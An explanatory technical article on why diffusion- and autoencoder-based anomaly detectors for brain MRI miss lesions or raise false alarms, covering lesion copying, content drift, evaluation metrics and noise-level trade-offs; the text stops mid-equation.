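# Why Diffusion-Based Anomaly Detectors Raise False Alarms and Miss Lesions in Medical Images

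## How a detector finds disease by reconstructing a healthy image

Anomaly detection in medical imaging means automatically finding abnormal regions in a scan, such as tumours or the scars of a stroke, without a fixed list of diseases to look for. In supervised learning, the more familiar approach, experts outline lesions by hand and a neural network learns to draw the same outlines. This works very well for well-studied diseases. On the main brain tumour benchmark, supervised networks now routinely score above 0.90 out of 1 for overlap with the experts' outlines, as Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, a review of 33 studies. But a supervised network tends to find only what resembles its training examples, and for most diseases nobody has enough examples. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedIAnomaly*,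 count over 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect more than 30 million people in the United States.

Unsupervised detectors need no lesion outlines for training. They learn from healthy scans what healthy anatomy looks like, and treat departures from it as suspicious. They score well below supervised detectors, so the case for using them rests on the range of abnormalities they can detect. The most common kind produces a *pseudo-healthy reconstruction*, an image of how the patient's scan would look without disease, and flags the places where the scan and reconstruction differ. According to *VariaFlow* (2026), a paper on a recent detector of this type, reconstruction is still the dominant approach in brain MRI because it gives an intuitive map of the suspicious pixels.

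### From scan to anomaly map

Researchers first align every scan to a common brain atlas, remove the skull from the image and rescale the brightness, since MRI brightness has no fixed unit. Then they train a generative model on the healthy scans. Of the 33 detectors in the review by Mahé and colleagues, 23 worked on flat slices and the other ten processed whole volumes, which are made up of small cubes called voxels.

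At test time, the model receives a patient's scan x and returns a reconstruction x̂. The *residual*, r = |x − x̂|, is the absolute difference between the two at each pixel.

Raw residuals are speckled. Reconstructions are also least accurate at sharp edges, so the brain's outer border and folds have high residuals even in healthy people. *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2018) reduces both problems with two steps that many later papers kept. A median filter replaces each voxel's residual with the median of the 5×5×5 block around it, and a slightly shrunken brain mask removes the outermost layer. The result is the *anomaly map*, which gives each voxel a score for how abnormal it seems. However, the median of 125 voxels is high only if at least 63 of them are high, so the filter also removes lesions much smaller than the block. The mask can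 remove lesions at the surface of the brain.

The detector then applies a *threshold*, the score above which it marks a pixel as abnormal. The 2018 paper set the threshold at the 98th percentile of the model's reconstruction errors, while *MCDDPM* (2024) used a fixed value of 0.2. This choice can change a detector's measured reliability a good deal. Finally, the program deletes flagged clusters of fewer than about six voxels, on the assumption that they are unlikely to be lesions.

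### Autoencoders and diffusion models

The early detectors were mostly autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (Baur, Denner and colleagues, 2020) compared many variants on one architecture. The standard version compressed slices of 128×128 pixels, or 16,384 values, into a code of 128 numbers. The short code is meant to keep lesions out of the reconstruction, because it has little room for anything unusual and the decoder was trained only on healthy brains. But the code also has little room for fine anatomy, so the reconstructions are blurred.

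A diffusion model has no such bottleneck. It learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most of these detectors build. Starting from a clean image x_0, the forward process adds a little random noise at each of T steps (1,000 in their experiments), and a schedule of small numbers β_1, …, β_T fixes how much. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time. A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, so the image at any step t has a closed form:

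x_t = sqrt(ᾱ_t)·x_0 + sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here ε is an image of noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β_s) from step 1 to step t. The first term is what remains of the scan and the second is the noise. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At steps 250, 500 and 1,000, the scan's weight, sqrt(ᾱ_t), is about 0.72, 0.28 and 0.006, and the noise's weight is about 0.69, 0.96 and 1.

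In training, the program picks a random healthy image, a random step and a random ε, and computes x_t. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's output. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, since the closed form rearranges to

x̂_0 = (x_t − sqrt(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / sqrt(ᾱ_t)

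An image generator starts from pure noise at step T and removes the noise step by step until it has an image of an invented brain. A detector has to reconstruct the brain of the patient who was scanned, so it adds noise to the scan only part of the way, up to a chosen *noise level* t, and denoises from there. *RDDPM* (2025) gives 250 steps as an example, a quarter of the number used in training. *Guided Reconstruction with Conditioned Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Behrendt, Maack and colleagues, 2023) used level 500, or the average of reconstructions from levels 250, 500 and 750, and went from the noised image to the clean estimate in a single step.

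The noise is meant to hide the lesion but leave enough of the patient's anatomy visible. The denoiser should then fill in the hidden area with healthy tissue, the only kind it was trained on. For example, if a lesion pixel is 0.35 brighter than its neighbours, the difference shrinks to about 0.25 by step 250. The noise on each pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.69, so the pixel no longer stands out. But a large tumour stays visible, because the noise averages out over thousands of pixels. *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Wolleb, Bieder and colleagues, 2022) reports this trade-off in one of the earliest diffusion detectors, which was trained on both healthy and diseased scans. Too little noise left the tumour in place, and too much destroyed the image.

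Diffusion models improved on the autoencoders. Behrendt and colleagues trained both on the same healthy scans. On new healthy scans, the plain diffusion model's average error was 0.014, less than half the autoencoder's 0.032. Its best overlap with the true tumours was 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the autoencoder.

### Two assumptions, two kinds of error

All reconstruction-based detectors assume that a model trained only on healthy images can reproduce healthy tissue faithfully but cannot reproduce lesions (Baugh, Reynaud and colleagues, 2024, *Image-conditioned Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection*).

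Ordinary training only rewards the network for reconstructing healthy scans accurately. Because the training data contains no lesions, the loss doesn't penalise a network that would reconstruct a lesion just as accurately. The detector relies on the network failing to reconstruct lesions, but this is a guess about how it will behave on images unlike any it has seen.

If the model wrongly reproduces a lesion in the reconstruction, the residual there is small and the detector misses the lesion. This error is called *lesion copying*. In *content drift*, the model changes the patient's healthy anatomy or brightness, and the detector raises a false alarm. A six-pixel example shows both errors. The third pixel is a lesion, and the residual threshold is 0.3.

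| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (lesion) | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Faithful reconstruction | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction with content drift | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reconstruction with lesion copying | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
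| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the faithful reconstruction, only the lesion's residual exceeds 0.3, so the detector correctly flags the lesion alone. The drifting reconstruction repairs the lesion equally well, but it also changes the fifth pixel from 0.60 to 0.20. That healthy pixel has a larger residual than the lesion, so no threshold flags the lesion alone. At 0.3 the detector flags both pixels, at 0.38 it flags only the healthy one, and above 0.40 it flags nothing. When the reconstruction copies the lesion, the residual there is 0.05 and the detector misses it. A threshold of 0.04 would have caught it, but only because every healthy residual in the example is exactly zero, which does not happen in real scans. Cai and colleagues regard some error on normal regions as inevitable because a network has finite capacity.

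Baur and colleagues found both failures in their comparison. When they replaced the 128-number code with one of 8,192 numbers that preserved spatial layout, the error on healthy tissue in their multiple sclerosis data fell by about a quarter, but the error on lesions fell by more than half. Detection got worse because the model was now copying the lesions. Another model, trained to make its output look realistic, produced the sharpest brain images in the study, but they often didn't match the patient's anatomy.

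The two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together, because whatever helps a model keep a patient's healthy tissue can also help it keep the lesion. *Conditioning*, which gives the denoising model extra information about the input scan, can have this effect. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, consider the implicit assumptions of reconstruction a major cause of the detectors' clinical shortcomings. They also question whether the residual is a suitable measure. If a lesion is about as bright as the healthy tissue that replaces it, even a perfect reconstruction leaves almost no residual.

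### Contrasts and datasets

A lesion's brightness depends on the scanner settings, which produce different *contrasts* of the same brain. In a T1 image, fluid is dark and white matter is brighter than grey matter. Old strokes show up as dark areas, but many tumours differ little from their surroundings. In a T2 image, fluid is bright, and so is tissue with excess water, including most tumours and the swelling around them. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from free fluid, so bright lesions beside the brain's fluid-filled cavities stand out.

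The choice of contrast can matter as much as the model. Baugh and colleagues tested their method on T1 and T2 images from the same collection of tumour patients, training a separate model for each contrast. The best overlap was 0.69 on T2 and 0.36 on T1.

Three public datasets recur throughout this research:

- IXI has scans of about 600 healthy volunteers from three London hospitals, in T1 and T2 but not FLAIR, and often serves as training data.
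- BraTS has scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, in T1 (with and without a contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR; its 2021 edition comes with expert outlines for 1,251 scans.
- ATLAS has T1 scans of stroke patients, mostly long after the stroke; detector studies commonly use 655 of them with expert outlines.

Researchers use two smaller datasets to test detection of small, scattered lesions. MSLUB covers 30 patients with multiple sclerosis. WMH contains scans with white matter hyperintensities, which are bright spots common in older people, and detector studies often use 60 of these scans.

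Training on IXI and testing on BraTS introduces a *domain shift*, a difference between training and test scans that is not disease, such as a different scanner. The outlines are also often incomplete. Bercea, Cattin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* that most datasets mark only one disease. A tumour pushes the tissue around it out of place, and that tissue often has no label. If a detector flags the unlabelled tissue, this counts as a false positive even though the tissue is abnormal.

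### How researchers count the errors

The most common measure is the *Dice score*, the overlap between the flagged pixels A and the true lesion pixels B:

Dice = 2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, though some papers give it as a percentage. Computing it requires a threshold, and many papers report the *best-case Dice*, the score at whichever threshold does best on the test data, which a clinic could not know in advance. The overlap figures given above for Behrendt and colleagues and for Baugh and colleagues are best-case scores. In the review by Mahé and colleagues, ten of the 28 studies with Dice scores chose the threshold this way.

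Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold because they summarize performance across all thresholds. *AUROC* is the probability that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5. *AUPRC*, also called average precision, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are lesion, and recall is the share of lesion pixels that the detector flags.

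Applied to the six pixels, the measures disagree:

| Reconstruction | Dice at 0.3 | Best-case Dice | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With content drift | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With lesion copying | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the detector missed the only lesion, yet three of the four measures are perfect. Those three depend on how pixels rank against each other within the test data, and the lesion still ranks first, though by only 0.05. The miss shows up only in the Dice score at a threshold fixed beforehand.

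AUROC can also be high when lesions are small and most of the flagged voxels are false alarms. Suppose a brain has a million healthy voxels and a thousand lesion voxels, and at some threshold the detector flags 80% of the lesion and 5% of the healthy tissue. That looks good on an ROC curve, which plots those two percentages against each other. But the detector has flagged 50,000 healthy voxels and only 800 lesion voxels, so its precision is under 2% and its Dice score is 0.03. AUPRC falls quickly in such cases. Mahé and colleagues report a real example, an autoencoder that reached an AUROC of 0.886 on MSLUB but an AUPRC of 0.203 and a best-case Dice of only 0.173.

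Two measures come closer to what a radiologist would notice. *False-positive volume* is the volume of healthy tissue that the detector flags in one scan, in cubic centimetres. With voxels of one cubic millimetre, the 50,000 false alarms amount to 50 cm³. *Lesion sensitivity* is the share of separate lesions that the detector finds, under a stated rule such as touching the lesion with one voxel or covering half of it. None of the 33 studies in the review reported a lesion-by-lesion measure, so a Dice score of 0.173 on multiple sclerosis could come from a detector that finds most of the lesions but outlines them badly, or from one that misses most of them.

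## Simulated lesions in brain MRI and the limits of reconstruction error

Researchers cannot tell from a low Dice score on real patients whether content drift or lesion copying caused it. They would need a second scan of the same brain without the disease, which they almost never have. In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by drawing lesions into scans of healthy people, which gave them both the diseased image and the healthy one underneath. They then tested an idealised detector that removes every lesion and errs only on the fine detail of healthy tissue, and found that even this detector misses many lesions.

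### When a lesion stands out

Call the healthy image h and the same image with a lesion x. Suppose that the model always removes the lesion and returns the healthy anatomy, with some error e at each pixel:

x̂ = h + e

At a healthy pixel j, the scan equals h_j, so the residual is |e_j|. At a lesion pixel i, the residual is |x_i − h_i − e_i|. If d_i = x_i − h_i is the change in brightness that the lesion caused, then the lesion pixel scores higher than the healthy one only if

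|d_i − e_i| > |e_j|

When the error underneath the lesion is small, this becomes |d_i| > |e_j|. A lesion pixel then scores higher than a healthy pixel only if it differs from the tissue it replaced by more than the reconstruction error at the healthy pixel. If a pair fails this condition, any threshold low enough to detect the lesion pixel also flags the healthy one. AUROC is the share of all lesion-healthy pixel pairs that meet the condition.

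Even when the average reconstruction error is low, a few badly reconstructed regions can score higher than the lesion. Meissen and colleagues point out that errors are larger at edges. Suppose fluid with a brightness of 0.9 borders tissue with a brightness of 0.4, and the model slightly blurs the border, equivalent to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. The pixels on either side of the border are then wrong by about 0.15. A lesion that brightens uniform tissue from 0.45 to 0.55 produces an error of only 0.10, so the detector flags the rims of the brain's fluid-filled cavities before the lesion. A median filter can remove thin rims like these.

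One possible remedy is to divide each residual by the model's predicted error at that pixel. Cai and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder that predicts its own error. Its best-case Dice on brain tumours was 0.36, no better than the 0.39 of a plain autoencoder. Some later detectors extend the idea and score each pixel by the spread of many possible reconstructions.

A different scanner can raise the error over the whole image. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on T2 scans of 653 healthy people and used the average residual of each slice to tell unusual slices from ordinary ones. The AUROC was 0.87 for slices from the same source with artificial lesions and 0.84 for tumour-free slices from BraTS, which came from other scanners. The average residual therefore detected a change of dataset almost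 as well as a lesion, and matching the brightness distributions of the two datasets made no real difference (0.85).

### A blind spot at ordinary brightness

Meissen and colleagues used 800 T2 scans of healthy young adults from a public challenge on medical anomaly detection. Brightness ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.446 outside the black background. They set aside 40% of the scans for testing and took the central slice of each. They then drew a disk with a radius of 20 pixels at a random place in the brain and filled it with a single brightness. These simulated lesions were large, covering about 1,250 pixels each.

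In their first experiment, they used a blurred copy of the healthy image as the reconstruction instead of a trained model's output, which guaranteed that it contained no trace of the lesion. They repeated this for lesion brightnesses from 0 to 1 and for blurs with a standard deviation of up to 5 pixels, and measured the average AUPRC.

With no blur, the residuals of healthy pixels are all zero, so any difference in brightness is enough to detect a lesion. But even a little blur sharply lowered the AUPRC for lesions with a brightness between about 0.2 and 0.6. The AUPRC fell much less for brighter lesions. This blind spot roughly matches the brightness range of healthy brain tissue in these scans. Few healthy pixels exceed 0.6, so a disk of brightness 0.9 nearly always covers much darker tissue and the difference in brightness is large. A disk of brightness 0.44 often covers tissue of nearly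 the same brightness. Meissen and colleagues expect a wider blind spot in scans where healthy tissue covers a wider range of brightness.

The experiment is artificial, but it fits the results of Baugh and colleagues, who detected real tumours far better on T2, where most are bright, than on T1, where many resemble their surroundings.

A second experiment changed the texture of the disk but barely changed its average brightness. In one version, Meissen and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels inside the disk, which destroys all anatomy in the patch and should be easy for a person to spot. The detector did badly, scoring about the same as it had on a plain grey disk of brightness 0.44. In two other versions, they warped the tissue towards or away from the centre of the disk, and the scores were even lower.

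Both results occur because the residual compares each pixel only with the reconstructed pixel at the same position. It ignores neighbouring pixels, so an unusual pattern of ordinary brightnesses does not itself raise the score. Warping moves tissue only a short distance, and a pixel's new value is often close to its old one. Real tumours also push healthy tissue out of place. A radiologist may notice this displacement first, but the residual detects it only where bright tissue has replaced dark tissue or the reverse.

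Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that their disks don't represent every disease. An organ or cavity of abnormal size, for instance, is not a change in brightness or texture. A uniform disk also lacks the soft edges and mixed brightness of a real tumour. But the simulation made the detector's task easier in one important way, by ruling out lesion copying.

### What happened with trained models

In the next experiment, Meissen and colleagues replaced the blur with trained networks. They used ordinary autoencoders with codes of different lengths, autoencoders whose codes keep the spatial layout of the image, and a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that builds its code from entries in a learned codebook. The VQ-VAE is known for accurate reconstructions and had by far the largest code, with about 328,000 numbers.

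They tested these models in two ways. First, they gave each network the healthy image and subtracted the result from the image with the lesion. A real detector wouldn't have the healthy image, but this test again rules out copying, because the network never sees the lesion. The same blind spot appeared, with detection worst at a brightness of about 0.4. The VQ-VAE behaved like a blur of 0.61 pixels and the ordinary autoencoders like a blur of 5 pixels, so blurring had been a reasonable stand-in for these models. Ordinary autoencoders with longer codes did slightly better than those with shorter ones, as expected if reconstruction error were the only problem.

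When the networks then received the image with the lesion, as in real use, the ranking of the ordinary autoencoders reversed, and those with longer codes did worse. The VQ-VAE's performance dropped the most. It still detected very bright disks, but its score fell quickly as the disks became darker. Across the models, lower reconstruction error tended to go with worse detection.

The visibility condition needs another term to account for copying. If the model copies a share c of the lesion's difference from healthy tissue, the residual at the lesion shrinks from about |d_i| to about (1 − c)·|d_i|. A larger code reduces the healthy errors |e_j| but also raises c. For example, a lesion with d = 0.30 stands out against healthy errors of up to 0.20 if the model copies none of it. If a better network halves those errors to 0.10 but copies 80% of the lesion, the lesion's residual is 0.06, which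 is within the range of the healthy errors. Baur and colleagues had found the same trade-off on real multiple sclerosis lesions when they enlarged their autoencoder's code.

None of these networks was a diffusion model (diffusion detectors for medical scans were only beginning to appear in 2022), so the findings only partly apply to diffusion detectors. The visibility condition still applies, because it assumes only that the detector subtracts a reconstruction from the scan. The explanation for texture also applies, as long as the anomaly map is a pixel-by-pixel residual. Blur is a poorer model of diffusion errors, because a diffusion model can return a sharp image with a fold in the wrong place or a shift in overall brightness. Its largest errors may therefore lie away from blurred edges.

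Accurate reconstruction is also less closely tied to lesion copying in diffusion models, which use noise to hide the lesion and have no compressed code whose size could be increased. In tests by Behrendt and colleagues, a diffusion model outperformed an autoencoder both at reconstructing healthy scans and at finding tumours. A detector can therefore become better at reconstructing healthy tissue and less prone to copying lesions at the same time, though how much it improves depends on the noise.

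### Accurate reconstruction far from the training data

Even a network trained only on healthy brains can reproduce a lesion. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for the simplest case, a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, with no thresholds or other non-linear steps.

Treat each image as a list of n numbers, that is, as a point in n-dimensional space, and subtract the average training image so that the data are centred on zero. A fully trained linear autoencoder with a code of d numbers finds the d directions in which the training data vary most. If these directions, at right angles and of length 1, are the columns of a matrix V, the reconstruction of a point x is

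x̂ = x·V·Vᵀ

This is the nearest point to x on a flat surface that passes through the training data. Now take any point that already lies on the surface. It has the form a = c·Vᵀ for some list c of d numbers, and its reconstruction is

â = c·Vᵀ·V·Vᵀ = c·Vᵀ = a

because Vᵀ·V is the identity matrix. The error is exactly zero. But the surface has no edge, so c can be as large as one likes and a can be as far as one likes from every training example. The detector then gives an extreme anomaly the lowest possible score.

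A two-dimensional example shows that a tighter bottleneck does not prevent this. Suppose every normal data point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A code of a single number is enough to reconstruct all of them, but it is also enough to reconstruct an anomaly at (1000, 1000) with no error. Bouman and Heskes show that the same can happen in a network with the common ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, and they report such failures in experiments on tabular data and real images.

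The short code limits how many kinds of variation an autoencoder can reproduce, but not how extreme each can be. For example, the ventricles, the brain's large fluid-filled cavities, naturally vary in size. An autoencoder that can reproduce small and large ventricles may also be able to reproduce ventricles larger than any in its training data, in which case a patient with dangerously enlarged ventricles would get a low anomaly score. Meissen and colleagues show a reconstruction in which an ordinary autoencoder partly accommodated an artificial lesion by enlarging the left ventricle, possibly for a similar reason.

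The proof establishes that such anomalies exist, but not how many real lesions are among them. A tumour with an irregular outline probably involves many kinds of variation that healthy brains lack. The proof also does not apply directly to diffusion models, which have no code of this sort. Still, it undermines the general argument that a network must fail on anything absent from its training data.

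### Do the detectors only find bright spots?

If bright lesions are easy to detect and lesions with ordinary brightness are hard, a trained model may do little better than the scan's brightness alone. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) had already tested this in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*. They adjusted the contrast of FLAIR scans so that the brightness levels were evenly spread, then used each pixel's brightness as its anomaly score, with no model of healthy anatomy. On several datasets of tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions, this gave better Dice scores and precision-recall curves than several learned detectors. In their 2022 paper, Meissen and colleagues took this as a sign that the learned detectors were only "white object detection" methods.

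FLAIR suits brightness thresholding unusually well because it suppresses the fluid signal, leaving many lesions as the brightest areas in the image. Bercea and colleagues also note that methods with blurry reconstructions were better at finding lesions on FLAIR. An extreme case helps to explain why. If a reconstruction is so blurred that it is a uniform grey of brightness m, the residual for a pixel of brightness x is |x − m|, which ranks pixels brighter than m in the same order as brightness does. But the residual also gives dark fluid a high score, whereas brightness gives it the lowest. This may be partly why thresholding beat the blurry models.

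Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison on tumours in FLAIR scans from BraTS 2021. They trained the detectors on tumour-free slices from the same dataset, so the learned models did not have to cope with a new scanner. Some of the results were:

| Anomaly score | Best-case Dice | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| FLAIR brightness | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.392 | 0.332 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.471 | 0.440 |
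| AutoDDPM, a diffusion detector | 0.580 | 0.601 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.755 |

Of the 27 trained detectors and variants in the full comparison, only the denoising autoencoder beat a brightness threshold on FLAIR, and it did so by a good margin. AutoDDPM came close to beating the threshold.

Brightness is a strong baseline only on scans designed to make disease bright, such as FLAIR. In the same study, Cai and colleagues also used brightness to tell diseased images from healthy ones in two sets of chest X-rays. It got an AUROC of 0.46 on both, slightly worse than guessing, while a plain autoencoder scored 0.68 and 0.56.

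In the most recent test, *MIRTO* (Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, 2026), a study of how researchers evaluate such detectors, compared four detectors trained on healthy T2 scans with the plain brightness of the T2 images of 312 tumour patients. Three of the detectors score residuals, and the fourth, AnomalyDINO, compares features of small image patches with those of healthy examples. The aim was to test whether T2 brightness would come within 0.05 Dice of at least one detector when both flagged the same average volume of healthy tissue. Brightness trailed every detector by more than that. With 20 cm³ of false positives per scan, the gap was 0.44 to 0.46 for the three residual models and 0.10 for AnomalyDINO.

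The likely reason is that a threshold on T2 brightness flags the ventricles and the fluid around the brain in every patient, healthy or not. A reconstruction contains bright fluid where healthy brains have it, so subtraction removes most of it and leaves the brightness that is out of place. The detectors therefore find spots that are brighter than healthy tissue would be at that position. This is a real advantage on T2 but a much smaller one on FLAIR, where the scanner has already suppressed the fluid. It is still detection by brightness, however, and most of the tumours in BraTS are bright on T2, so the comparison is not evidence that the detectors can find a lesion inside the blind spot.

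Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also scored the same patients by FLAIR brightness, with more mixed results. When they calculated AUROC for each patient and took the average, FLAIR brightness reached about 0.95, the best residual model 0.93, and the other two about 0.87. FLAIR brightness also had the highest average AUPRC per patient. With thresholds chosen on other patients to allow about 20 cm³ of false positives, however, its Dice score was only about 0.32, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for the residual models. When they ranked the voxels of all patients together, the best residual model had a clearly higher AUROC than FLAIR brightness, and the other two did not differ significantly from it.

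Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee suggest, but have not tested, the explanation that FLAIR brightness ranks voxels well within each patient but is on a different scale in each one. Suppose that in one patient the tumour scores 0.8 and the brightest healthy tissue 0.6, while in another the tumour scores 0.5 and the brightest healthy tissue 0.4. The ranking is perfect in both patients, but a threshold of 0.7 misses the second tumour, and a threshold of 0.45 flags healthy tissue in the first patient. This difference in scale lowers Dice at a common threshold but does not affect AUROC calculated separately for each patient.

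The FLAIR comparison is also unequal, as Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee acknowledge, because the models received only T2 images. FLAIR's lead within patients means that choosing a better contrast can help more than training a model, though the models may still have improved on the T2 images they were given.

The three studies are therefore compatible. Most learned detectors do worse than a brightness threshold on FLAIR, where tumours are already among the brightest tissue, but much better than one on T2, where healthy fluid is bright too. The low Dice score for FLAIR in the 2026 study doesn't overturn the earlier results, because Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee fixed the threshold beforehand and limited the false positives, while Cai and colleagues reported the best Dice at any threshold. The 2026 study also didn't include a detector trained on FLAIR. The denoising autoencoder, which learns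 by removing coarse, blotchy noise from healthy scans, still shows the clearest improvement over a brightness threshold on FLAIR.

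## How the amount and pattern of added noise decide which errors occur

Wolleb and colleagues observed that a diffusion detector leaves a tumour in place if it adds too little noise and destroys the image if it adds too much. In *Mask, Stitch, and Re-Sample* (2023), Bercea, Neumayr and colleagues measured both errors at six noise levels in T1 scans of stroke patients.

### Six noise levels on stroke scans

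They trained their model on healthy brains from two public collections, IXI and FastMRI+. For testing, they took the middle slice of each of the 655 ATLAS scans and shrank it to 128×128 pixels. Radiologists saw no lesion in 215 of these slices, so the team used them as the healthy test images. They discarded another 20 because of unlabelled imaging artefacts, which left 420 slices with strokes.

On the healthy slices, they compared scan and reconstruction with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which looks at brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Identical images score 100. On the stroke slices, they measured AUPRC and best-case Dice, both in percent here:

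| Noise level t | SSIM, healthy slices | AUPRC | Best-case Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.10 | 2.79 | 5.84 |
| 100 | 69.14 | 3.15 | 6.55 |
| 150 | 62.10 | 3.66 | 7.58 |
| 200 | 56.26 | 3.86 | 7.95 |
| 250 | 52.38 | 3.93 | 7.82 |
| 300 | 48.39 | 4.25 | 8.39 |

As the noise level rose from t = 50 to t = 300, SSIM fell by 32 points and the Dice score rose by only 2.5. In Bercea and colleagues' example, the lesion disappeared from the reconstruction only above t = 200, and by then the healthy tissue had visibly changed too. The extra noise reduced lesion copying but increased content drift, a trade-off they call the "noise paradox". The new false alarms probably cancelled most of the gain from reduced copying.

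They then split the stroke slices by lesion size. The best-case Dice scores, again in percent, were:

| Noise level t | Small (under 71 pixels, 209 slices) | Medium (152 slices) | Large (570 pixels or more, 59 slices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.34 | 6.77 | 18.06 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 8.14 | 19.78 |
| 150 | 3.90 | 9.08 | 21.32 |
| 200 | 3.14 | 9.44 | 22.35 |
| 250 | 2.65 | 9.57 | 22.38 |
| 300 | 2.17 | 9.65 | 24.83 |

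Detection of small lesions was best at a noise level of t = 150 and was worse at t = 300 than at t = 50. Detection of medium and large lesions was best at t = 300, the highest level tested, so even more noise might have improved it further. No single level suits lesions of every size, and a lesion's size is unknown until it is found.

False alarms lower the Dice score more when the lesion is small, so the columns are not comparable. A detector that finds every pixel of a 50-pixel lesion but also flags 500 healthy pixels scores 0.17. If it found every pixel of a 1,000-pixel lesion with the same 500 false alarms, it would score 0.80. Every score for small lesions lies between 2% and 4%, so the detector practically failed at all six noise levels, and the peak at t = 150 is weak evidence that this exact setting is best. The steady rise for large lesions is more convincing.

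Accuracy can also fall and then rise as the noise level increases. *Modeling and Reversing Brain Lesions Using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a three-dimensional diffusion model on BraTS was 0.132 at level 300, 0.078 at level 500 and 0.100 at level 700. Bercea and colleagues concluded that tuning the noise level t was the wrong approach, and proposed AutoDDPM, which replaces only the tissue that looks abnormal.

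### Why folds disappear before large lesions

The 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, which Bercea and colleagues also used, gives the amount of noise at each level. Because each β is small, ᾱ_t, the product of the factors (1 − β_s), is close to e raised to minus the sum of the βs. The first 200 βs add up to 0.416, so ᾱ_200 ≈ e^(−0.416) ≈ 0.66. Dividing the noise's weight in the noised image by the scan's gives the strength of the noise on the scan's own brightness scale:

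σ_t = sqrt((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t)

| t | ᾱ_t | Weight of scan | Weight of noise | σ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |

A single bright pixel soon disappears in this noise, but a network can pool the pixels of a larger structure. Averaging n pixels divides the noise by the square root of n, so a patch of n pixels that differs from its surroundings by d stands out from the noise by a ratio of

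d·sqrt(n) / σ_t

Take three structures that all differ from their surroundings by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1: a piece of a cortical fold covering 10 pixels, a small lesion of 30 pixels and a large one of 570. Their ratios are:

| t | Fold (10 pixels) | Small lesion (30 pixels) | Large lesion (570 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 41 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

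At t = 200 the fold is barely distinguishable from chance, but the large lesion is still obvious. The large lesion's ratio would not drop to 1.3 until about t = 580, when the fold would be almost gone. A small lesion and a fold fade at nearly the same rate, so any noise that hides the small lesion also damages the folds.

The calculation gives the order in which structures disappear, but not the exact noise levels at which they do. It treats the patch's shape as known in advance and ignores the network's training. A denoiser trained only on healthy brains tends to produce healthy tissue wherever the evidence is uncertain, which is presumably why Bercea and colleagues saw lesions disappear soon after t = 200 rather than at 580. Many models also scale brightness from −1 to 1, which doubles every ratio but leaves the order unchanged.

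Researchers usually explain the same effect with spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of waves. Long waves, or low frequencies, carry broad shapes, and short waves carry edges and fine detail. In natural images the long waves are much the stronger, and power falls steeply as frequency rises. Noise that is independent at every pixel, called white noise, has the same power at all frequencies. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022), a paper on image generation, derives what happens when the two combine. If v is a wave pattern of length 1, u the image and ε white noise with variance γ², then on average

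|v·(u + ε)|² = |v·u|² + γ²

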